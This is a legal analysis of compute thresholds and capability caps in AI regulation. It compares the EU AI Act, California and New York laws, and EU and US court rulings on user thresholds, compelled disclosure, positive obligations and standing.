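Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The count includes computation used for any step that improves the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

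A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold or of learning that it will. Under Article 52, the provider can argue in the notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission may reject the argument. It may also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

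Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, among other things. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test the models (partly by attacking them), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and cyberattack. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

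California's compute threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The penalty is at most $1 million for each violation.

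New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the law much closer to California's, with the same operations threshold and revenue test, though developers have only 72 hours to report an incident.

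### Amazon's objections to the 45-million line

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform is "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Such a platform must assess the risks its service creates, change the service if necessary, pay for an independent audit and a supervisory fee, publish a register of its advertisements and give vetted researchers access to data. The Commission designated Amazon's store as a very large platform in April 2023. Amazon argued before the General Court that the user threshold violated Articles 7, 11, 16, 17 and 20 of the Charter. Article 7 protects private life, including confidential business information, and Article 20 guarantees equal treatment.

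The General Court rejected all five claims in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* on 19 November 2025. The duties clearly interfered with Article 16, but Amazon did not dispute that they had a basis in law and left the essence of its freedom intact. The judges noted that Amazon could still bring buyers and sellers together. Because consumer protection involves political, economic and social choices, the Court applied the same lenient test as in *Fedesa*.

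Amazon mainly argued that marketplaces pose no systemic risk because online shops, unlike banks, do not depend on one another, so trouble at one does not spread to the next. The Court replied that the law uses "systemic" differently, to describe risks to society that could affect a significant part of the population. Amazon had also pointed out that its advertising rules banned political, deceptive and discriminatory content, but the Court took those rules as a sign that a marketplace could spread such content. AI developers should expect the same treatment, since a company whose published safety policy discusses biological weapons will struggle to persuade a court that its models could never help anyone make one.

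The judgment demands less of the legislature than *Fedesa*, in which the Court of Justice at least listed a duty to choose the least onerous measure. The General Court said that the mere existence of a less restrictive measure cannot establish a breach of Article 16. It still examined Amazon's proposals, one of which was to assess each platform individually or to let a company rebut a presumption, as the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology firms, does. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria when it drafted the challenged law and concluded that case-by-case assessment would be slower and more expensive. Amazon did not contest that, and the judges thought the delay would take resources away from the Commission's supervision.

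Amazon also argued, unsuccessfully, that the Commission had underestimated the law's cost. The Court held that an overly optimistic impact assessment does not make a law disproportionate, and observed that Amazon had produced no estimate of what it would cost to change its own computer systems. To succeed with this argument, an AI developer would need figures for the cost of testing, staff and delayed releases. Even those might not be enough, since the Court repeated that consumer protection can justify significant losses.

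On equal treatment, the Court asked whether the legislature had drawn an arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate distinction. Amazon claimed that illegal goods are more common on small marketplaces, which have less reputation to lose. The Court answered that a large platform can expose more people to such goods, and that Amazon's checks, though effective so far, could still fail later. It considered retailers that sell only their own stock not comparable, because they know what is on their websites.

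The judges quickly rejected Amazon's property claim because administrative burdens do not take a platform away from its owner. Amazon's expression claim challenged the duty to offer customers recommendations that do not rely on profiling. The judges accepted that this duty interfered with Amazon's commercial expression, but held that the interference was justified because consumers could choose either kind of recommendation and legislators have more discretion in commercial matters.

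The Court was strictest on confidentiality. Under Article 7 it asked whether disclosure went beyond what was "strictly necessary", though it added that public authorities may intrude further into business affairs than into private life. It accepted the advertising register because the register covered a limited part of Amazon's business (advertising brought in 7 per cent of revenue) and left out how successful the advertisements were. Researchers could see confidential data only after proving that they could protect it. A developer's best argument would therefore probably be about secrets, above all against a duty to publish detailed training methods.

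### What happens when the count is disputed

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own goods and those of other sellers on the same website, and only the second activity makes it a platform. It had more than 83 million users but claimed that only about 30 million counted as platform users, an estimate based on the value of the other sellers' sales. The Commission could count all 83 million because Zalando could not tell which users had seen the other sellers' offers, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23* (2025). *Zalando v Commission* (2025), an analysis by the law firm A&L Goodbody, adds that the law leaves each company responsible for choosing a reliable method that does not underestimate the number of users.

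In October 2026, the General Court ruled against Technius, which runs the adult video site Stripchat. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Technius had reported about 31 million users after subtracting visitors who left without doing anything. The Commission thought the company had already excluded most of these visitors and was subtracting them twice, and put the figure at about 62 million. A year after the designation, Technius recalculated and got 37 million, still below the threshold for designation. The Court held that a designation depends on the data reported by the date of the decision, and that the lack of an official counting method did not make the law too uncertain.

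Developers will have similar arguments over FLOP. A company that runs hundreds of failed experiments, reuses part of an older model and derives several products from a single base has to decide which operations belong to which model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let providers choose their own method of estimation as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. On the reasoning in *Technius*, a court would probably let the Commission reject a badly reasoned estimate without producing a perfect one of its own, and a developer with poor records would bear the consequences, as Zalando did.

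None of these rulings is final yet. Retail Insight Network reports that Zalando has appealed to the Court of Justice. Amazon has also appealed, according to *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (Tar, 2026). Technius had a little over two months from the October judgment to decide whether to appeal.

The Commission has also appealed in the Amazon case, although it won. MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission objects to the judges letting Amazon attack certain provisions of the law. Amazon had used a plea of illegality, which lets someone who contests a decision argue that the law behind it is invalid. The plea matters for AI because the deadline for a direct challenge to the AI Act passed in 2024, and a developer could hardly have met the strict conditions for one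 anyway. A developer would first need a decision addressed to it, such as a fine or a refusal to accept its rebuttal, and would then have to argue that the threshold behind the decision was unlawful. If the Commission wins its appeal, fewer provisions may be open to such a plea.

### How far the analogy reaches

The similarities with the AI Act are considerable. Both laws use a numerical threshold to decide which companies must assess and reduce risks, and neither forbids companies to grow. Both also give companies fairly clear warning and spare small ones. The General Court's reasons for rejecting case-by-case assessment would apply equally to AI regulators, who have few experts and little time before a release.

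The AI Act is also more favourable to companies in one respect, since it contains the rebuttable presumption that Amazon unsuccessfully asked for. But rebuttal is not easy. Under a similar mechanism in the Digital Markets Act, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, lost its first attempt to avoid that law in 2024. The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* reports that on 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the Court of Justice to reject ByteDance's appeal. The judges follow such advice in about four cases out of five. A developer who relies on the word "exceptionally" in Article 52 of the AI Act should expect a comparable burden of proof.

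The analogy between user thresholds and compute thresholds is weakest on what the number measures. If a marketplace with 45 million users carries a dangerous toy, more people can buy it than on a marketplace with one million, so the user count is itself part of the risk. FLOP measures only the computation used to train a model, and a company can train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and offer it to 200 hospitals for summarising records.

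Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, reads the judgment as basing systemic risk on reach, scale and disproportionate impact on society. The hospital supplier could argue that it has none of these. The Commission could answer that the AI Act defines systemic risk differently, that foreseeable harm to health, safety or security is enough even if a model has few users, and that one person could do great harm with a capable model. Stanescu's broader argument also helps the Commission. He sees the judgment as an example of a style of regulation familiar from banking, in which the law selects a few important companies and intervenes before harm occurs, and judges review it only lightly. The AI Act fits that description closely.

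The Commission also adjusts the user threshold when the EU's population changes, which happens slowly. The FLOP threshold has to keep up with a technology that changes every few months, so Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary. If the Commission left the figure unchanged for years despite new evidence, a developer would have a stronger claim than Amazon did that the threshold had become manifestly inappropriate.

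### How well computation measures danger

All else being equal, a larger training run usually produces a more capable model, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of language performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, efficiency improves roughly threefold a year, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, yet Epoch estimated that training its base model took around 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold.

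Distillation widens the gap because a smaller model can acquire much of a larger "teacher" model's skill with relatively little compute. The AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, but the recital does not settle whether compute used to train the teacher also counts. New York's original bill explicitly covered distilled models, even relatively cheap ones, if they cost more than $5 million.

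Developers also use computation after the initial training. Both the European and the Californian totals include reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results, but not the computation a model uses to answer a question. Since 2024, companies have sold models that do better on hard problems by working on them for longer, so two customers can get quite different abilities from the same weights depending on what they pay.

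Epoch concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable and was released half a year later. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had found better returns from reinforcement learning on a smaller base model than from another very large pre-training run. It expected training compute to rise again in later models. A threshold set between the two models would have covered the weaker one and missed the stronger one. The finding does not show that the EU AI Act treated either model wrongly, because both almost certainly exceeded its threshold.

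Sara Hooker, then head of research at Cohere's non-profit laboratory, argued in 2024 that the relation between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for compute thresholds to work. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, researchers on AI governance, defended the thresholds the same year as a first filter, because a developer can estimate computation before training and a regulator can check it, whereas finding dangerous abilities requires testing. They did not think that computation alone should determine which safety measures a developer must take. The AI Act similarly uses a compute threshold to determine which providers must test their models, and the test results to determine what those providers must then do.

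Two hypothetical models illustrate how a court might deal with the errors. Model A comes from a company that uses older methods. Model B appears a year later, and its developer gets three times as much from each operation.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| What A's methods would need for the same result | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
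| Under the AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Outside, unless the Commission designates it |
| Under SB 53 | Below the line | Below the line |

The AI Act thus presumes a risk in the weaker model but not in the stronger one. The company behind Model A could invoke Article 20 of the Charter, much as Amazon did when it argued that small marketplaces were the dangerous ones. Its argument would be stronger than Amazon's, because the Commission could not reply that Model A reaches more people. But the Act allows both errors to be corrected, since Model A's developer can try to rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate Model B on its benchmark results. A court that looks only for an arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate distinction would probably uphold the rule.

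The company would have a better argument that its own model lacks high-impact capabilities. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so benchmark results well behind the leaders would be good evidence. If the Commission dismissed that evidence without explanation, the company could challenge the decision on its facts without showing that the threshold itself is unlawful. Article 20 would be more useful against a law with the same threshold and neither correction.

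The same weaknesses would matter less in the United States, where rational basis review allows a rough threshold. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would need some evidence that models above the threshold are more dangerous, and the prospect of catching most of the strongest models would probably be enough to justify a duty to test.

### Publishing what a threshold requires

Most of the American duties are duties to publish, so the free speech question is about compelled speech. The leading case is xAI's challenge to another Californian law, AB 2013, which has no compute threshold. The law requires anyone who offers generative AI to Californians to post a high-level summary of the training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources, the number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information, and the dates of collection. It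 is roughly equivalent to the training summary required by Article 53 of the AI Act.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law during the lawsuit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his order. He first held that the law probably compels only commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between AI models. He reasoned that someone who wants medical answers, for example, has an ordinary reason to ask whether a model learned from medical data. xAI had argued that California wanted to influence the opinions the company's models express by exposing the data behind them. The judge found nothing in the statute to support this, and noted that the remark about biased data xAI quoted came from a trade union federation backing the bill, not from a legislator.

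American courts use two tests for commercial speech. *Zauderer* (1985) is lenient toward laws that require factual and uncontroversial information, while *Central Hudson* (1980) applies intermediate scrutiny. xAI had proposed *Zauderer*, but the judge chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertisements. He thought it implausible that the summaries would be useless to every consumer. He still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win later, if evidence showed that the summaries hardly help consumers or that the law demands more than necessary, but this was not enough for an injunction. He also rejected the claim that "dataset" was too vague, since xAI had used the word in its own complaint without difficulty.

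xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supported California in July, arguing in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, describes a sceptical panel that referred to the court's recent rulings for laws on drug prices and climate disclosure. Ten days later there was still no decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

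SB 53's requirement to disclose a model's release date and intended uses would be easier to defend, because these are plainly factual. The requirement to publish a framework for catastrophic risk would be harder to defend, because a company must explain how it judges a danger that experts dispute, which is closer to an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit stopped California from making social networks report how they define and treat hate speech and extremism, because this forced them to take a public position on controversial subjects. California could reply that SB 53 lets each company choose its own approach, that weapons and cyberattacks are not political labels, and that the largest developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. The outcome would depend heavily on whether a court saw the framework as product information or as a statement of views.

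### A published proposal for a cap

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that nobody knows how to build superhuman AI safely, published a draft international agreement. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and later modifications of a model that use more than 10²³ FLOP. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need official monitoring. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

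The cap is a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. Epoch estimates that training GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would be legal, and that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times the limit. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, so a cluster of 16 running continuously would reach the level at which monitoring starts in about a week and the cap in about two years.

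Putting the cap in a treaty would not protect it from court review. The Court of Justice tests agreements against the Charter before the EU concludes them, and in Opinion 1/15 (2017) it blocked a deal with Canada on airline passenger data because several clauses breached privacy rights. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that no treaty can give the government powers that the Constitution denies it.

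### The cap in Europe

The essence of a right, which Amazon did not raise, would be a serious issue for a compute cap. Whether a developer under a cap could carry on its business, as Amazon could, depends on how a court describes that business. If the business is making AI systems, the developer can still train small models, sell specialised ones and build products on existing models, but if it is developing the most advanced models, the cap ends it.

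The case law favours the broader description. The Court of Justice upheld the bans on hormones and snus, although both ended particular products completely. A manufacturer whose only product was snus could still, in law, sell something else. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would probably pass on that approach. Research is a harder case, because the draft also restricts work on more efficient training methods. A scientist entirely barred from studying a question loses more than a company that must change its product, so Article 13 of the Charter would offer a stronger essence argument than Article 16.

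The state would also have to show that the cap works. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could match a 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP run within the cap in less than three years. The restriction on research is meant to prevent this, so the cap's effectiveness depends on the part of the proposal most open to challenge. Without that restriction, a legislature would have to keep lowering the cap, which would restrict more and more ordinary science and business.

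A developer challenging a compute cap as unnecessary would argue that a compute threshold is a less restrictive measure. That argument would not be enough to win under the *Amazon* approach to Article 16. Under the stricter review that applies to serious interferences with expression or research, the legislature would have to explain why testing, secure development and control over releases could not prevent the harm. It would answer that an AI system might become dangerous during training, before anyone tests it. The July intrusion at Hugging Face, which did not depend on any release, gives some support to that concern.

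Developers could also base an expression claim on *Autronic*, the satellite dish case, since a computer is at least sometimes a means of receiving information. But the dish picked up existing programmes, whereas a training run makes a new model, and few courts would treat every industrial input to a medium as part of the medium. The case would help more against a rule that stopped people from running existing models on their own computers, because they use them to obtain information much as Autronic's customers used the dish.

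### The cap in the United States

Defenders of a cap would start with *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York officials had closed an adult bookshop near Buffalo under a public health law because people used the premises for prostitution. The owner argued that closing a bookshop restricts speech. The Supreme Court rejected the argument by six votes to three. It did not apply the *O'Brien* test, because the law concerned sexual conduct that expressed nothing and covered any building. By analogy, a limit on electricity or water use would not become a speech law merely because a data centre had to obey it.

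Developers would cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publications used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers, producing 14 of the state's 388 paid newspapers, had to pay, and the *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* alone paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck the tax down, though it found no hostile motive. It reasoned that a special tax on the press gives the state a way to pressure it, and that a tax falling on a few large newspapers looks like a penalty. Minnesota could have raised the money with a general tax.

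*Arcara* distinguishes the newspaper case as one where a rule about something non-expressive inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. A cap on AI training falls between the two precedents. It would apply to models of proteins and weather as well as language, which brings it nearer to *Arcara*. But in practice it would mainly stop a handful of companies whose models produce text and images, which is uncomfortably close to the ink tax. A cap on all large computations would remove the impression that the government was singling anyone out, but it would also forbid climate simulations that endanger nobody.

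The threshold laws are open to the same objection, because SB 53's full duties apply only to companies above both 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. California has a stronger defense than Minnesota had for its ink tax on large newspapers, because large training runs plausibly create risks that small ones do not. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court accepted different treatment of one speaker when a special characteristic of that speaker justifies it, and TikTok's size was part of the justification.

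If a court applied *O'Brien* to a cap, the government could show an important interest unrelated to anyone's opinions, and the dispute would be about the burden on expression. A cap at MIRI's figure would prevent developers from making a whole class of models, and the government would need evidence that this did not burden substantially more expression than necessary. The deference Congress received in the TikTok case would help, although that law left the app a way to stay in the United States. Developers who have already bought chips might also seek compensation, but under the takings cases they would have to show more than a loss of value, since the chips remain useful for other work.

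### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states are trying to settle the level of scrutiny in advance. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, requires government restrictions on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. This standard is close to strict scrutiny, and it applies whether or not the computation involves speech. A developer in Montana could therefore make the state justify a limit without first arguing, under *Arcara* and the ink tax case, that the limit burdens speech.

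The act lists compelling interests that can justify a restriction, including the safety of critical infrastructure, protection against fraud and deepfakes, and the prevention of nuisances from data centres. It also requires risk management for critical infrastructure that an AI system controls. A state could defend a cap meant to prevent attacks on a power grid as a way to keep critical infrastructure safe, but it would have to prove that a milder rule would fail.

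The act will probably affect towns and state agencies most. It is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can pass a cap that overrides it, and federal law would prevail over it. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a network of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, has since adopted a similar model bill. New Hampshire legislators have proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution, where it would also bind the legislature.

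## Citizens' claims for and against limits, compared with developers' claims

Montana's Right to Compute Act protects individuals as well as companies, so a hobbyist could use it to challenge a rule that stopped her from running a model at home. Other citizens want more limits. A woman whose colleague has made fake nude pictures of her, or a patient whose hospital has poorly protected computers, may want the state to restrict a model it has left unregulated.

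When a user objects to a limit, the judge asks whether the state can justify it, as in a developer's case. When someone demands a limit, the complaint is that the state did too little, and the judge must decide how much protection it owed. European judges decide this using positive obligations, which are duties on the state to act. They developed these duties in cases about rubbish, online abuse and the climate, but no court has yet applied them to a general failure to regulate AI.

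### Known dangers

On 28 April 1993, a methane explosion at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul buried houses in the slum below it. Maşallah Öneryıldız lost nine relatives. Almost two years earlier, an expert report had warned that the tip had no means of preventing such an explosion. The city council took no urgent measures and opposed a district mayor's attempt to have the tip closed. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had breached the right to life under Article 2 of the Convention.

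The judgment requires states to regulate dangerous activities before anyone in particular is at risk. The rules must suit the level of danger and cover licensing, operation, security and supervision. If the authorities know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to people's lives, they must also take practical steps to prevent it. The Turkish government replied that councils had contested the expert report, that moving thousands of residents was a matter of long-term policy, and that the residents had chosen to live there illegally. The judges noted that no court had set the report aside, and that the authorities had taxed the residents and supplied them with services. They accepted that a state need not bear an impossible or disproportionate burden, but found that a gas-extraction system would have been affordable and that warning the residents would not have been enough.

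The duty applies to any activity that may endanger life, "whether public or not", according to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, so it could cover private AI companies. The AI Act already imposes safety duties on providers of the most capable models, so an applicant would have to show that these rules were defective or that nobody enforced them. The applicant would have a stronger case, closer to the one in Istanbul, if a national agency had confirmed that a model on public sale was letting unskilled people shut down hospital systems and the government had then done nothing for two years. The government would have little defence in that situation. A forecast that some future model may cause a catastrophe is much less immediate, and engineers may not agree on a remedy as simple as the gas pipe in the Istanbul case.

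### Online abuse

In 1999, someone placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a twelve-year-old Finnish boy. The police could not identify the person because the law on confidential communications barred the internet provider from naming its customer. In *K.U. v Finland* (2008), Finland argued that the act was a crime and that the boy could seek damages from the server's operator. The Strasbourg court (judgment on BAILII) found a breach of his right to private life. It reasoned that a criminal offence deters few people if the police cannot identify the offender, and that compensation from a provider does not replace bringing the offender to justice. The court called free expression and confidentiality primary considerations, but held that they must sometimes yield and that the legislature had to reconcile the competing rights. Finland had changed its law by the time of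 the judgment, but the change came too late to help the boy.

A state would probably fail this test if it had no usable law against AI-made sexual images of real people. In *Volodina v Russia (No 2)* (2021), the court found a breach because the authorities had done too little about a man who spread his former partner's intimate photographs and used fake profiles in her name. But *K.U.* leaves the choice of means largely to the state, so it does not oblige governments to require filters in image generators.

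A possible duty to make offenders traceable would affect other users' privacy. The Court of Justice addressed this conflict in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). It let states require the temporary storage of all users' internet addresses to fight serious crime, partly because an address may be the only lead in an online offence. It did not let them require the storage of everyone's other traffic data for that purpose. By analogy, a duty to record which account made an image would be easier to defend than a duty to keep every conversation with a chatbot.

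### Diffuse future risks

Climate change harms almost everyone to some degree, and most of the harm lies in the future. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024) is therefore the closest precedent for someone who wants protection from advanced AI in general. Four elderly women and an association of more than 2,000 older women argued that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming. The judges found, by 16 votes to one, a breach of Article 8, the right to private and family life, which they interpreted as including effective protection from the serious effects of climate change on health and well-being. Switzerland had gaps in its climate legislation, had not quantified national emissions limits, and had missed an earlier target.

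The judges held that states have little discretion over whether to commit themselves to fighting climate change, but wide discretion over how to do it. The court's reasons do not transfer easily to AI. It relied on strong scientific evidence, on targets that states had accepted in treaties, and on decades of inadequate action. Experts disagree far more about catastrophic AI risk, and no treaty sets a measurable target. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI calls for states to assess and reduce risks but does not specify by how much.

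An applicant might do better by challenging how a government reached its decision. The judgment also repeats older principles that require a state to conduct suitable studies before it decides on complex environmental questions, though it does not need complete data. The state must also let the public see the conclusions and hear the people affected. If judges extended these principles to AI, a government that had studied the dangers and chosen light regulation would be much safer from such a challenge than one that had refused to look.

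### Who counts as a victim

Applicants to the European Court of Human Rights must be victims, and the court does not hear complaints on behalf of the general public. Someone who fears a future violation must produce convincing evidence that it is likely to affect them personally. For climate cases, the court required both intense exposure to harm and a pressing need for individual protection. None of the four women met this test because, although heatwaves had made their lives harder, none had shown a critical medical condition that available precautions could not relieve.

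The association succeeded because the court created a separate rule for representative bodies. An association must be lawfully established, have the defence of human rights among its stated purposes, and be qualified to act for the people affected. Its members need not be victims. The court justified the rule by citing the complexity of climate litigation and the weak political position of the people warming will hurt most, including future generations.

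An association worried about AI could make the same points, but the court has since confined the rule to climate change. *Cannavacciuolo v Italy* (2025) concerned illegal dumping and burning of waste in an area near Naples with almost three million inhabitants. The judges found a breach of the right to life and held that uncertainty about the pollution's precise effect on each applicant did not remove the state's duty to protect them. But they rejected the applications of five environmental associations. ClientEarth's *Victim or not* quotes the court's explanation that the wider standing belonged to the "specific context" of climate change. Opinio Juris' *Not a Leg to Stand On* (2025) criticises the two rulings as inconsistent and argues that they have made standing even less certain.

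Individuals would also struggle. In May 2025, the court rejected two Italian climate complaints, although one applicant's town had suffered a severe storm and the other lived in a region with rising temperatures and floods. According to Völkerrechtsblog, applicants need concrete medical evidence linking their condition to the complaint. Jones Day's *Climate Inaction and Human Rights* (2025) concludes that such claims remain possible in principle but require a great deal of proof. A person who fears an engineered pandemic is in much the same position as everyone else, whereas the target of a deepfake can show that she has already been harmed.

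### No general duty in the United States

In 1984, a father in Wisconsin beat his four-year-old son, Joshua DeShaney, so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage. County social workers had recorded earlier signs of abuse but had not removed him. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the county had not violated the Constitution, because the due process clause limits what the state may do to people and does not guarantee them a minimum level of safety.

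According to Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*, it made no difference that the county knew of the danger and had said it was willing to help. A duty to protect someone can arise when the state has a special relationship with them, as it does with prisoners and with patients confined against their will. A prison might therefore violate the Constitution by letting a defective AI system decide who receives medical care, but a government would not violate it by letting the public buy the same system.

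Some state constitutions offer more protection. In December 2024, Montana's highest court ruled for young people who relied on their state constitutional right to a clean and healthful environment, and struck down a law that kept greenhouse gases out of environmental reviews. No comparable right to safe AI exists. For now, Americans who want protection from AI have to persuade legislators, and courts consider the danger to them mainly when the government cites it to defend a law that a company has challenged.

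### How citizens reach a court

A private person can ask the EU courts to annul a law directly only if it concerns them individually. Since *Plaumann* (1963), claimants have had to show that the measure sets them apart from everyone else. The claimant in that case, a clementine importer, lost because anyone could have entered the same trade. The more people a law affects, the harder this is to show. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji could not challenge the EU's emissions targets because climate change affects everybody. *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* describes two cases brought by associations of judges and prosecutors as chances for the Court of Justice to revisit the rule.

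National courts offer a better route. A student who lost access to a chatbot because a regulator enforced the AI Act could sue in her own country and argue that the Act breached the Charter. Only the Court of Justice can declare an EU law invalid, so a national judge who shared her doubts would have to refer the question to it. Most of the leading rights cases reached the Court this way, including *Digital Rights Ireland*, which began with cases brought by a campaign group in Dublin and more than 11,000 people in Austria. But this route suits complaints about what an EU law does, and a citizen who thinks the Act is too weak has no rule to ask the Court to annul.

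Anyone, including associations, may complain to the national authorities that supervise the AI Act, and approved consumer organisations may sue companies that harm consumers by breaking it. Both procedures can help to enforce limits that the legislature has enacted, but neither can create new ones.

In the United States, claimants must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by six votes to three because platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and the users could not trace particular removals to the officials. The users also claimed they were injured as readers of other people's posts. The Court called this theory "startlingly broad" and said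 a listener needs a concrete, specific connection to the speaker.

A chatbot user could often meet that requirement more easily than the users in *Murthy*. If a statute forced a company to switch off a service she subscribed to, the cause of her loss would be clear, and her account would show the connection. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), consumers successfully challenged a ban on advertising drug prices, although they were only the audience. But a user who objects that officials privately urged a company to make its model more cautious would face the same problem as the users in *Murthy*, since the company might have done so anyway. She might also have to show that the chatbot counts as a speaker.

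Americans who want stricter rules for someone else are in a weaker position. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors who neither prescribed nor used an abortion pill lacked standing to challenge the drug regulator's decision to relax the conditions on it. By analogy, a citizen who thought a regulator had approved an AI model too readily would need to show how the approval injured her in particular.

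### Why developers sue first

Companies seldom have these difficulties. They receive the fine or order directly, know exactly what the law cost them, and can afford years of litigation. Developers therefore bring most of the cases and rely on their users' rights in court. American judges sometimes allow this even in ordinary litigation. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let an Oklahoma beer seller invoke her young male customers' right to equal treatment. European judges considered users' freedoms in *Scarlet Extended* and *UPC Telekabel*, although internet providers were fighting those cases.

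Borrowing users' claims works well if the company wants to supply what its users want to receive. For example, a law that forbade chatbots to discuss abortion would harm both in the same way. A judge can test this by asking whether the company would provide the content without the law. By Minnesota's account, xAI would fail that test on nudified images because it would not provide them anyway.

Citizens' and developers' interests also diverge in less obvious ways. A company can comply by blocking more than the law requires, or settle a lawsuit and leave the legal question open, as Character Technologies did. Its users have no say in either decision. xAI opposes California's requirement that developers describe their training data, while a user may want that description to choose a model. Most refusals come from a company's own policy, and free speech rights usually don't protect users against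 such policies. Brown discusses the philosopher Marciel's view that citizens have an interest in being well informed and in their fellow citizens being well informed. That interest could justify requiring chatbots to answer questions on controversial subjects or present contrasting answers, which developers would probably challenge as compelled speech.

The comparison below covers limits on both continents. The European column combines case law from the EU courts in Luxembourg and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, and several entries rest on analogy because no court has ruled on AI.

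| Holder of the claim | Right | Usual review in the EU | Usual review in the United States | Limit most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer facing higher costs | Freedom to conduct a business | Lenient, unless officials have a vague veto | Rational basis | Capability limit with official approval |
| Developer whose model loses value | Property | Lenient for control of use, stricter for deprivation | *Penn Central* balancing, with compensation as the usual remedy | Capability limit on an existing model |
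| Developer as speaker | Expression | Strict for political content, more lenient for commercial content | Strict if the law targets protected content | Output restriction |
| User who seeks or publishes output | Expression, including receiving information | Strict if the interference is serious | Unsettled for private answers, strict for much published content | Output restriction |
| User whose messages a filter reads | Private life and data protection | Strict, above all if the provider stores or reports messages | Limits on government searches, if the law compels the scanning | Output restriction with a filtering duty |
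| Researcher | Scientific freedom and expression | Probably strict, though few rulings exist | Very strict for bans on publication, rational basis for experiments | Compute cap that extends to research |
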